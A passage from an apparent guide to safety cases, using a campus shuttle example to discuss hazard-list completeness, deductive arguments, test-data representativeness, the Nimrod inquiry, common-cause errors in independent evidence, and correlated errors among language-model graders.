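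ONR also told Westinghouse to reconcile this list with the one in its probabilistic analysis. Comparing two lists is one of the few practical tests of completeness, because a hazard on only one list reveals a gap in the other. It can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both lists miss. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards for the shuttle, another lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the hazards, the total is 15 / 0.6 = 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are missing. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same hazards, which is likely when they have similar training.

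More commonly, the evidence that the list is complete is about the people who made it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the argument should cite evidence that a competent team carried out the hazard analysis using accepted practice, and leave the details of the analysis outside the argument. This keeps the argument short enough to read. But a competent team following accepted practice can still miss a hazard, especially in a new kind of system, because accepted practice comes from experience with older ones. Rushby likewise writes that standards may not anticipate the novel hazards of new systems.

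A theory of what causes accidents can help show whether a safety argument covers the whole claim. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by Michael Holloway in which a teenager called Jon wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game and has to convince his father that Tim is a safe driver. Jon argues that Tim meets the legal requirements, has never had an accident, has a reputation for safe driving, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. These points sound reasonable, but it isn't clear why the argument should consist of these four. Bloomfield and Rushby would like to see data on how young men drive and what the risk factors are. Jon's father could then check the four points against the known causes of crashes. He might notice, for instance, that none of the four concerns how many other teenagers will be in the car.

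Completeness is much easier to establish when the thing to be covered is a document. The guidelines for aircraft software, DO-178C, include reviews of whether the software's high-level requirements match the requirements for the whole system. In Rushby's reconstruction, the argument is that everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the software requirements, and that the software requirements contain nothing extra. A reviewer can check both claims by going through two finite lists. Rushby reported in 2015 that no serious aircraft incident had been traced to faulty software, though some had been traced to faulty requirements. We would expect this if engineers are good at covering what is written down but less good at writing down everything that matters, although we can't tell from the record how much these reviews contributed.

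### Does a deductive step remove the doubt?

Bloomfield and Rushby require every interior step of an argument, meaning every step from claims to a higher claim, to be deductive. The step "we have dealt with the identified hazards, so the system is probably safe" is not deductive. The argument has to include a side-claim that makes the conclusion follow.

Requiring the step to be deductive is useful, as the shuttle shows. Its three sub-claims allow 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 hits per million hours, which add up to exactly 1, so the top claim follows only if unlisted hazards cause no hits at all. That is almost certainly false, since somebody could trip over a dropped bag and fall in front of the shuttle. An author who thought of the step as merely persuasive might never notice this problem. It can be fixed by reducing the three allowances to 0.5, 0.15 and 0.15, which still exceed the original estimates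 of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and replacing A1 with the side-claim that unlisted hazards cause at most 0.2 hits per million hours. The total is still 1, so the step is still deductive, but it no longer depends on a complete list.

The doubt has not gone anywhere, though. Suppose a reviewer is certain of the three sub-claims and 90 per cent confident that unlisted hazards stay within their 0.2. In the deductive version the step is certain and one premise has a probability of 90 per cent. In an inductive version without the side-claim, the reviewer would have the same worry about the step itself. Either way, the reviewer has the same reason to hesitate over the top claim. (The deductive version actually gives a minimum. Unlisted hazards might exceed 0.2 while the listed ones cause so few hits that the total stays below 1.)

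Weaver and colleagues, who regard safety arguments as inductive, and Rushby could both accept all of this. They disagree less about how much doubt there is than about where an author should put it.

That choice still matters in practice. When a side-claim has its own box, an author can attach evidence to it and name a person responsible for it, and a reviewer can challenge it directly. Doubt about a step is easier to overlook because it has no box. But the logic can also become a formality, since an author can make any step deductive by adding the premise "nothing else could go wrong", which only restates the gap. A hurried reader may then trust the conclusion more than before because the step is now valid.

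One can tell a good side-claim from an empty one by asking what evidence, short of an accident, would count against it. Directly confirming the allowance of 0.2 for unlisted hazards would take about 15 million hit-free hours, but the developer could sort the shuttle's near misses by cause. If several came from unlisted causes, the allowance would look doubtful long before anybody was hurt. It is harder to say how much evidence would be enough for the premise that nothing else could go wrong. So the demand for deduction moves the doubt into a premise, and whether this improves the argument depends on how well somebody then tests that premise.

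### Making a claim easier to cover

A developer who finds a gap can add evidence or narrow the claim. The shuttle's developer could limit G1 to daylight. The evidence would then cover the whole claim without another simulation, with an estimate of 0.5 against a limit of 1.

Restricting the claim to daylight is honest. Operators often put systems into service with restrictions, and a shuttle that stops at dusk may still be worth having. But the safety case then needs a sub-claim that the shuttle will detect that it is getting dark and reach its depot in time, or that a person will reliably call it in. The service must also match the claim, because a claim about daylight cannot justify a timetable that runs until ten at night.

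The developer could go on to exclude rain, then term time, then the stretch of road outside the library. Each exclusion makes the claim easier to cover but less useful, because it applies to fewer of the trips people want to take. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lists this fault under "definition" and gives the example of a system that is safe on Tuesdays. Reviewers therefore have to judge coverage and definition together, because judging coverage alone rewards the developer for every exclusion.

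The terms in a claim can narrow it less visibly than a list of exclusions does. The shuttle's case defines a hit as any contact while the shuttle moves, so it does not count a cyclist who swerves to avoid the shuttle and hits a wall. The word "identified" is the most convenient way to narrow a claim, because a developer who identifies only one hazard and deals with it can truthfully claim to have mitigated all identified hazards. A more thorough developer who finds fifty must deal with all fifty to claim the same. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator of British military aircraft, warns about a diagram that claims all identified hazards are mitigated and cites only the hazard log as evidence. It adds that such approximations can discourage people from examining the hazards further.

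In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, the judge Charles Haddon-Cave (2017) endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly that a safety case should argue "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe". They argue that no system is absolutely safe. They also want the case to show where the system still needs work, which an author trying to prove safety has little incentive to do. The new wording claims less, but the author still needs a side-claim that the list of risks leaves out nothing important, because "the risks" presumably means all of them.

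### Operating conditions and test data for learned components

Much of the evidence for a machine-learned component, such as the part of the shuttle that recognises pedestrians, comes from running it on test data. The developer therefore needs to define the conditions that the data should cover, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). These can include the place, weather, time of day and kind of traffic. To define the shuttle's ODD, the developer would have had to specify whether the service runs at night, and that would have revealed the missing evidence at once.

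A list of conditions does not produce a complete list of situations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation and says tests should instead cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Car makers often use classification trees for this, dividing the possible inputs into branches such as dry road and wet road. The paper argues that an operational design domain (ODD) is too complex for a tree and calls for more general methods. Even ten conditions with four values each give about a million combinations.

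Test data may cover every condition but in the wrong proportions. Suppose a developer tests the detector on 10,000 images, 100 of them taken at night, and the detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 10 per cent at night. On the test set it misses about 1.1 per cent. In service, where 20 per cent of the hours are dark, it would miss 2.8 per cent if pedestrians were equally common by day and night. A reviewer who checked only whether the test set included night images would not notice this problem.

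This test set lacks representativeness. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines this as a relationship between the distribution of a whole dataset and the real conditions it should model. Properties such as accuracy and traceability are more local, so every image in a dataset can be accurate while the dataset as a whole is misleading. The study measures representativeness only where the ODD overlaps with the conditions at the place of use. If it never snows on the campus, a lack of snow does not count against the data. If the campus has fog but the ODD excludes it, the measurement excludes fog too, and the safety case has to address it another way.

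*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies the idea to objectives that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is preparing for AI. These would require a developer to specify how complete and representative the data must be, and later to confirm that the test set covers the whole ODD. The study defines a target distribution for each operating parameter, then measures how far the data depart from it. It concludes that coverage analysis gives meaningful assurance only if the dataset adequately represents the ODD.

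One of the measures it considers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. It is the average, under one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two. For the shuttle's target of 80 per cent day and 20 per cent night, and a test set with 1 per cent night images, it comes to:

```
0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.99) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.01)  ≈  0.43
```

With no night images, the last term would divide by zero and the divergence would be infinite, making the gap obvious. But the measure is not symmetric. If an analyst swaps the two distributions, the same empty category gives a divergence of only ln(1 / 0.8), or about 0.22. A reviewer who sees a small number should ask which order the analyst used.

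A representative test set can also leave rare conditions poorly covered. If the campus has thick fog in one hour out of a thousand, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten foggy ones, far too few to show how well the detector works in fog. The developer can collect extra images of rare conditions, measure the miss rate in each condition separately, and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. This is the same calculation as for the night rate, and it also depends on having the shares right.

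It also depends on someone having thought of the condition. If nobody recorded who was in a wheelchair, no divergence measure will show that the test set contains no wheelchair users. In service, the detector may also receive inputs from outside the ODD. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore requires the surrounding system to ensure that a learned component receives only inputs consistent with the conditions considered in its development. For the shuttle, this could be a fog sensor that stops the vehicle, which the safety case would then also have to cover.

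### The Nimrod safety case

The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod had almost every fault of coverage. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the fire that destroyed Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan in 2006, and the inquiry published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had worked on the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the inquiry's executive summary (*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*), BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work.

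Some hazards were in both groups, so the percentages cannot simply be added. One of these was hazard H73, a fire caused by a duct that carried very hot air through a bay near the fuel tanks. This hazard killed the crew. BAE Systems had closed 60 per cent of the hazards on the list, but that figure did not show that the remainder included a catastrophic fire.

A reader of the reports could have found this gap without special knowledge of aircraft, by checking which hazards were still open. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how much work was unfinished at the handover meetings in 2004, the project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team later dealt with the outstanding risks and rated H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. From then on, a reviewer who counted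 the open hazards would have missed the gap, because a closed hazard is evidence of coverage only if it was closed for a good reason.

The list was also incomplete. The Military Aviation Authority explains that a valve just ahead of the bay could release fuel during refuelling in flight, which could then run back along the fuselage and get in through joints and seals. Crews had seen fuel escape from this valve before, but the safety case did not identify the danger. Haddon-Cave concluded that this was the most likely source of the fuel. If so, the aircraft caught fire without any component failing, since the valve and the hot duct both worked as designed. A fault tree that starts from failed components could have been complete within its scope and still not have included this accident.

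Elsewhere the case addressed the hazard but described the aircraft wrongly. It stated that the bay had a system to detect and suppress fires, but the bay had neither. It also stated that crews used the hot duct only while starting the engines, but they used it routinely throughout a flight. Both statements addressed the right hazard, so a check of coverage alone would have passed them. Finding the errors required comparing the statements with the aircraft. The authority thinks that anyone who operated the Nimrod would have caught the mistake about the duct, but Haddon-Cave found that none of the operators or engineers at the fleet's base had helped write the case. He recommended giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role in future, and renaming safety cases "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming safety at the start.

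Haddon-Cave also complained that safety cases were too long and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Asking for coverage would make this worse if reviewers measured coverage by the number of hazards. The Nimrod team could have added a hundred minor hazards to the list, closed them all, and reported a much higher closure rate without examining the hot duct.

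## Dependence between lines of support

Counting items of evidence can mislead a reviewer, just as counting closed hazards can. Ten favourable reports on the shuttle's brakes give little more support than one if their authors all worked from the same wrong drawing. When two lines of support each address a whole claim, the second adds confidence only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Engineers call an error that invalidates several lines at once a common-cause error.

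The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of two analyses that share a flawed model. Suppose two engineers analyse the shuttle's brakes, one by building a fault tree and the other by asking what would happen if each component failed on its own. Both use a drawing that shows two separate hydraulic circuits, and both conclude that no single failure can disable the brakes. But the circuits on the real shuttle share a fluid reservoir, so one leak disables both.

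Neither engineer reasoned badly, but the second analysis could not have exposed the error in the first because both relied on the same incorrect drawing. A second analysis would have helped if the first engineer had misread the drawing or made an arithmetic mistake, but somebody has to look under the shuttle to find a mistake in the drawing itself.

### Conceptual and mechanistic independence

Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, distinguish two ways methods can differ. Conceptually different methods rest on different theories. For example, dynamic analysis runs a program, while static analysis examines its code without running it. Mechanistically different methods apply the same theory in different ways, such as testing a program on a desktop computer and then on the hardware that will control the vehicle. They generally consider conceptual independence more valuable.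 Two simulators from different companies give the shuttle's developer only mechanistic independence, and if both move pedestrians by the same rules, any error in those rules will affect both.

Rerunning a test suite provides neither kind. If the software and the inputs have not changed, the second run will normally give the same results as the first, and a test with the wrong expected answer will pass again. The rerun can reveal little except an intermittent fault, such as a loose cable.

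Rerunning the shuttle's simulation with new random numbers adds slightly more support. The first run had 20 hits in 50 million hours, so its estimate of 0.4 hits per million hours has a standard error of about 0.09 from chance alone. Another 50 million hours with similar results would reduce that to about 0.06. But if the simulation wrongly assumes that pedestrians always look before they cross, the extra hours won't correct that error.

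Weaver, McDermid and Kelly recommend at least two items of evidence for any safety-critical goal, with at least conceptual independence between them. They accept a single item for less critical goals, because more than one such goal would have to fail before a hazard arose. Accepting a single item is reasonable only if the less critical goals do not tend to fail together, so a reviewer still has to check for dependence between them.

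Weaver and colleagues warn that even two conceptually independent methods lose their independence if both rely on the same incorrect data. Their example is a control flow graph, a diagram of the possible paths through a program. If the graph leaves out a path, static analysis and testing could both miss it.

### What a shared error costs

Suppose the shuttle's developer supports G2, the claim about late or missed detection, with the simulation and with road tests. In the road tests a safety driver rides round the campus while instruments record how late the shuttle detects each pedestrian. Suppose also that if G2 is false, each method has a 10 per cent chance of misleading the developer by giving a favourable result anyway. The chance that both mislead is:

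```
P(both mislead) = p² + ρp(1 − p)
```

Here *p* is the chance that each method misleads, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two errors. The first term is the chance that both methods mislead if their errors are independent. The second is the covariance of the errors, which is ρ times *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of each error. With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the chance that both mislead is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037.

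| Errors | ρ | Both mislead | Road tests mislead, if the simulation does | Remaining doubt about G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Partly shared | 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% | 3.6% |
| Fully shared | 1 | 10% | 100% | 9.1% |

The last column gives the remaining doubt of a reviewer who initially thought G2 was as likely to be false as true, and who assumes that both methods would give favourable results if it were true. The simulation alone would reduce this reviewer's doubt to 9.1 per cent. If the errors are fully shared, the road tests do not reduce it further.

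A small chance of a common-cause error is enough to produce a correlation of 0.3. Suppose the simulated pedestrians are based on recordings from July, when most students were away, and the road tests also took place in July. If there is a 3.2 per cent chance that this makes both methods wrong, and each also has an independent 7 per cent chance of being wrong for some other reason, the chance that both are wrong is about 3.7 per cent.

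Adding a third method that also relies on the July recordings would still leave a chance of just over 3.2 per cent that all three mislead. More evidence of the same kind could not reduce that chance below 3.2 per cent, because the error in the July recordings would affect every method. If the developer instead removed the shared error by using recordings from October, the original two methods would both mislead only 0.5 per cent of the time.

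### Why the correlation is rarely known

Estimating ρ from experience would require many false safety claims that people had assessed with both methods. Among 100 such claims, both methods would mislead on about one if their errors were independent and on about four if the correlation were 0.3. A sample of 100 could easily be too small to distinguish these cases, and no developer has even that many systems whose safety claims turned out to be false.

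The problem is worst where failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at such low failure rates. They also think the subjective arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom.

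A reviewer who cannot estimate the correlation ρ can still work out how large it could safely be. If the developer can tolerate a 2 per cent chance that both methods mislead, the formula gives a maximum ρ of 0.11. The reviewer can then judge whether dependence that weak is believable, which it is not if both methods relied on July.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Much of the best evidence about shared errors comes from software. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and uses the answer that most of them give. If the versions failed independently, two would rarely fail on the same input. Some engineers also hoped to save work on testing by running two versions and assuming that the output was correct whenever they agreed, but this method would miss any fault common to both.

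Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. A program counted as failing a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

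The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right results on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 tests. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

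Some pairs of programs were far more dependent than others. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of the same tests. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same test. Version 24, also from Irvine, failed 260 times, but never on the same test as any of the nine Virginia programs. So even a good estimate of the correlation for one pair would be little help in estimating it for another.

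About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer checked only whether the angle at one of the points was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not ambiguity in the specification. The version written by the programmer with the most real-time experience also shared several faults with other versions.

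Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their experiment covered only one problem, that the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that voting systems may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but did not claim that voting is useless. The result still provoked a dispute, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accused some proponents of N-version programming of describing their work inaccurately.

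Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used the same specification with five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three with a majority vote failed 131 times, so voting removed about two-thirds of the failures even though the programs were clearly dependent.

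### Some inputs are hard for everyone

The students' programs failed together even though the students did not copy from one another. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a general explanation. Of all the people who might write the program, let θ(*x*) be the proportion whose version would fail on input *x*. If θ is higher for some inputs than for others, two programs will tend to fail on the same inputs, even if the programmers never meet.

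The chance that one randomly chosen program fails on a random input is the average of θ. The chance that two both fail is the average of θ², which is:

```
P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ
```

Suppose every program handles the same 80 per cent of inputs correctly, and half of all programs fail on each of the other 20 per cent. A single program then fails on 10 per cent of inputs, so *p* is 0.1. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 1 per cent of inputs. Instead, both fail on a quarter of those 20 per cent, or 5 per cent of all inputs. The earlier formula then gives a correlation of 0.44.

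Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if θ is constant across all inputs that can occur. This condition is demanding because no such input may be harder than any other. They also doubt that one correlation coefficient can describe the problem, since the chance of a shared failure varies from input to input. The shuttle's figure of 0.3 could therefore be an average over clear afternoons, when the errors hardly ever coincide, and foggy evenings, when they nearly always do.

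Since a variance cannot be negative, two programs drawn at random from the same population will, on average, fail together at least as often as if their failures were independent. Methods that are deliberately different can fail together less often than that. If the road tests concentrate on the situations that the simulator handles worst, the correlation could fall below zero, and at −0.11 the two methods would never both mislead. The developer should therefore choose the second method with the weaknesses of the first in mind.

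### Multi-legged arguments

A multi-legged argument supports one claim with two or more arguments, called legs, each with its own evidence, assumptions and reasoning. Bloomfield and Littlewood relate the idea to the saying that two heads are better than one in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. A British defence standard suggested a logical proof of correctness for one leg and statistical testing for the other. Sometimes the legs differ only in who prepared them.

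Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, tried to calculate how much confidence a second leg adds. They warn against assuming that two legs that each justify 90 per cent confidence together justify 99 per cent. The shuttle's developer would be making this assumption by multiplying the 10 per cent doubt left by one leg by the 10 per cent left by the other.

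In one example, the claim is that a safety system fails on at most one in a thousand occasions when it has to act. The first leg of the argument is a series of tests without failures, usually 4,602. The second is a formal verification that the system meets its specification. The tests depend on an oracle, which decides whether each output is correct and may be wrong. The verification depends on the specification, which may also be wrong. A single misunderstanding of what the system should do could cause errors in both the oracle and the specification.

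The model is a Bayesian network, a set of variables with a record of which ones depend directly on which others. An expert states how likely it is that the specification is wrong, that the oracle is wrong, and that both are. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the claim is true after the tests and the verification. Littlewood and Wright call this probability "confidence" and the probability that the claim is false "doubt". They assume, pessimistically, that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every system passes verification against a wrong specification.

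A second leg can greatly reduce doubt. With one set of beliefs, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045. That is still about three times the 0.014 a reviewer would get by multiplying 0.12 by 0.12.

The benefit depends heavily on whether the specification and the oracle would be wrong together. In another example, the expert gives the specification a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The doubt remaining after both legs is 0.00022 if the oracle would be right in all of those cases, but 0.098, more than 400 times as much, if it would be wrong in all of them. Partial dependence can also remove most of the benefit. With a correlation of 0.375 between the two errors, adding verification to the tests lowers the doubt only from 0.074 to 0.062.

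### When a favourable finding lowers confidence

Most people would expect a second favourable result to help at least a little. Littlewood and Wright found an example in which it does harm:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 |
| Successful verification only | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 0.999627 |
| Tests and successful verification | 0.9671 |

Adding the successful verification to the tests multiplies the doubt by almost 90. This expert thinks a system built to a correct specification has only about a 1 per cent chance of being perfect, and an imperfect one almost never passes verification against a correct specification. Any system passes verification against a wrong specification. A pass is therefore more than a hundred times as likely if the specification is wrong, and it raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04 to 3.7 per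 cent. The expert also believes a wrong specification nearly always goes with a wrong oracle, so the tests lose much of their value.

Similarly, suppose an automatic checker finds no faults in 100,000 lines of new code for the shuttle. Engineers who expected dozens might suspect that somebody had set up the checker incorrectly. If the same person set up the simulator, the engineers would have reason to trust the simulation less too.

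Skipping the verification to keep the higher figure would be a mistake. If the expert's beliefs are reasonable, the lower figure is better because it reflects more evidence.

Littlewood and Wright found their example with a numerical search, and they admit that some of the beliefs in it seem unrealistic, such as the initial near certainty that the specification is correct. They could not find an example in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowers confidence, and they suspect their model rules this out. The model leaves out evidence about the competence of the people involved and assumes that the tests perfectly represent real use. Its pessimistic assumptions may exaggerate the effect.

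The example disproves the rule that more favourable evidence always increases confidence, but it does not show how often real experts would hold beliefs that break the rule. Its figures should not be used to set the confidence in any real safety case.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A developer might now ask several language models to test a system or grade its output, and treat their agreement as independent support. Researchers can measure the dependence between language models directly, which they can't do in most safety analyses, by asking many models the same questions with known answers.

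Measurements show a lot of dependence between models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models that shared a developer or base architecture, and for models that were individually more accurate. Replacing the graders with more accurate models may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

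When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

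Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models were equally accurate, averaging their predictions would reduce error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of the correlation must come from events that nobody could have foreseen, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the exact figure may not apply to current models.

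Models can make the same errors because the questions are hard or because particular models are similar. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to separate these causes. Each model answered a set of difficult science questions five times, and the study compared how often two models gave the same wrong answer with the rate expected from the other models' answers to the same question. This comparison helps a developer choose models that are less alike than most. A reviewer of a safety case should also look at the total rate of shared errors, because a dangerous output that every grader misses is just as dangerous whether they missed it because they are similar or because it was hard to spot.

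Suppose the shuttle's developer asks three models to read reports of near misses and flag the serious ones, and each model misses 10 per cent of them. If the misses were independent, a majority vote would miss 2.8 per cent. Now suppose that the models miss only hard reports, which make up 20 per cent of the serious ones, and that each model has a separate 50 per cent chance of missing each hard report. The majority vote then misses half of the hard reports, or 10 per cent of all serious reports, which is no better than one model. If the developer instead sends a report to a human whenever any of the three models flags it, only 2.5 per cent are missed, but there are more false alarms.

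Dependence between a grader and the system it grades is another risk. If both come from the same developer, the grader may approve the wrong answers that the system is most likely to give. A reviewer should ask how often the grader misses that system's known failures, since a good average score on other questions could hide the problem.

### How a reviewer looks for dependence

A GSN diagram may show two circles under a goal without showing that both reports used the same spreadsheet. To find out, the reviewer has to trace each item of evidence back to its sources and see where the trails meet. The shuttle's reviewers could look for these things:

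| Shared source | Example from the shuttle | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | One program calculates the distance to pedestrians in the simulation and the road tests | Measure some of the distances by hand |
| Data | Both methods use pedestrian traffic from July | Repeat part of the work with data from October |
| Models | Both brake analyses start from the same drawing | Compare the drawing with the vehicle |
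| Assumptions | Both methods assume that the cameras are clean | Repeat some tests with dirty lenses |
| People | One engineer decided what counts as a late detection | Ask an outsider to classify a sample of the recordings |

For each shared source, the reviewer can ask which items of evidence would be lost if it were wrong. If all the support for G2 would be lost, the developer needs to check that source or find evidence that does not rely on it. Otherwise, the reviewer should treat the affected items as a single line of support when considering that error.

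Dependence between people is easy to underestimate when they work in separate offices for separate employers. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the programmers worked at two universities on opposite sides of the United States, and every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. People with similar training may make the same assumptions without discussing them.

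The table also has no row for shared difficulty. Two methods could use different tools, data and people and still both be weak on a small child who steps out between parked vans, because the simulator may not include such a child and one may never appear in the road tests. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for common ways of failing and change their designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs fail differently. The shuttle's reviewers could do something similar by asking the people who ran the simulation and the road tests, separately, which pedestrians their method handles worst. If both groups mention children near parked vans, a few hundred staged crossings with a child-sized dummy would probably be more useful than another 50 million hours of simulation.

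## Directness and relevance of the evidence

If two firms separately audited the shuttle's engineers and both reported that the engineers work carefully, the reports would be independent but indirect. A reviewer would still have to infer from them how often the shuttle hits people. The reports would still be relevant, because careful work is related to safety. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives an extreme example of irrelevance, the argument that a system is safe because the sky is blue.

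Evidence can be direct without being relevant, or relevant without being direct. Suppose the shuttle's developer has just replaced the detection software:

| | About the new software | About the old software |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Track trials of the new software | Track trials of the old software |
| Indirect | An audit of the team that wrote the new software | An audit of the team that wrote the old software |

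Trials of the old software are the right kind of evidence, but they tested a different product. The developer can repeat them on the new software, or show that the change could not have affected detection. Showing this is sometimes easy in ordinary software, where the door controls may share no code with the cameras. It is rarely possible for a neural network, because retraining can alter its response to every image. The audit of the new team does concern the new software, but repeating it would add little, since careful people also make mistakes.

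Weaver and colleagues define relevance differently, as the extent to which evidence directly addresses a safety goal. The working group would call this directness. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, use "relevance" much as the working group does, and give the example of whether somebody reviewed the correct version of the code.

### Measuring one thing and claiming another

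Evidence about a product can be indirect too, because engineers often measure something easier than what they care about. *5 criteria for credibility* (Jackson, 2013), a talk to a group concerned with software certification, gives the example of an epidural pump. A controller switches the pump on and off, and the drug then travels through tubing to the patient. The patient receives the full dose that leaves the pump only if nothing in between leaks or blocks. Measurements at the pump's outlet are therefore direct evidence about the pump but indirect evidence about the dose the patient receives.

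Jackson puts the Airbus accident at Warsaw in the same class, because the designers had used the state of the wheels as a stand-in for whether the aircraft was on the ground. He recommends stating requirements in terms of people and physical things, and treating the system as a chain that includes users and equipment as well as the computer.

For the shuttle, a log might show that the computer sent the brake command within 0.2 seconds of detecting a pedestrian on each of 1,000 occasions. This is only indirect evidence for a claim about how often the shuttle hits pedestrians, because stopping in time also depends on the brakes, the tyres and the state of the road. A reviewer can check what evidence supports each of these links. Here the fault tree covers the brakes, but no evidence covers braking on wet leaves.

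### The dispute over process evidence

Engineers disagree most about process evidence, meaning evidence about how people developed or checked a product. Jackson's examples include statements that a company built its system using IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, that the quality assurance department reviewed the requirements, and that testers achieved full branch coverage of a component. Full branch coverage counts as process evidence because it means only that the tests took every branch in the code at least once. It describes how thoroughly the testers worked, not how the component behaved.

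Jackson calls such arguments "delegation" and gives them minimal credibility. The developer in effect lets the people who wrote a standard decide what makes a product safe. Jackson accepts this for consumers but not for producers. Somebody buying a kettle has to trust the safety mark because they can't take the kettle apart in the shop, but the manufacturer can examine it. He therefore wants developers to build the safety case around the product.

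Many standards assign software to integrity levels and call for more demanding techniques at the higher ones, on the assumption that the resulting software will have fewer critical failures. Weaver and colleagues also object that often nobody can check this assumption, either before the software goes into service or afterwards, because software failures are hard to detect in accidents, companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and the required failure rates are extremely low.

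Those low rates are also the best argument for process evidence, because they put direct testing out of reach. If harmful events happen independently at a constant rate λ (lambda), the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). To support a limit of one event per million hours with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs so many event-free hours that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing them:

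```
e^(−λt) = 0.05
t = −ln(0.05) / λ = 3.0 / (1 per million hours) ≈ 3 million hours
```

One shuttle running 4,000 hours a year would take about 750 years to complete the test. One hit during the test would raise the required time to about 4.7 million hours, and two hits to about 6.3 million.

Even 3 million hours would be enough only under several assumptions:

- Hits happen independently and at a constant rate. A week of ice, with several hits close together, would break this assumption.
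- The test hours resemble the service in weather, crowds and everything else that affects the rate.
- Nobody changes the shuttle in a way that matters. After a major software update, the developer may have to start counting again.
- Somebody notices every hit. If the recording equipment misses half of them, the developer needs 6 million hours.

The confidence figure means that a shuttle at or above the limit would pass this test at most 5 per cent of the time. Readers can easily mistake it for a 95 per cent chance that a shuttle that has passed is within the limit, but that chance depends on what else the reviewer knows.

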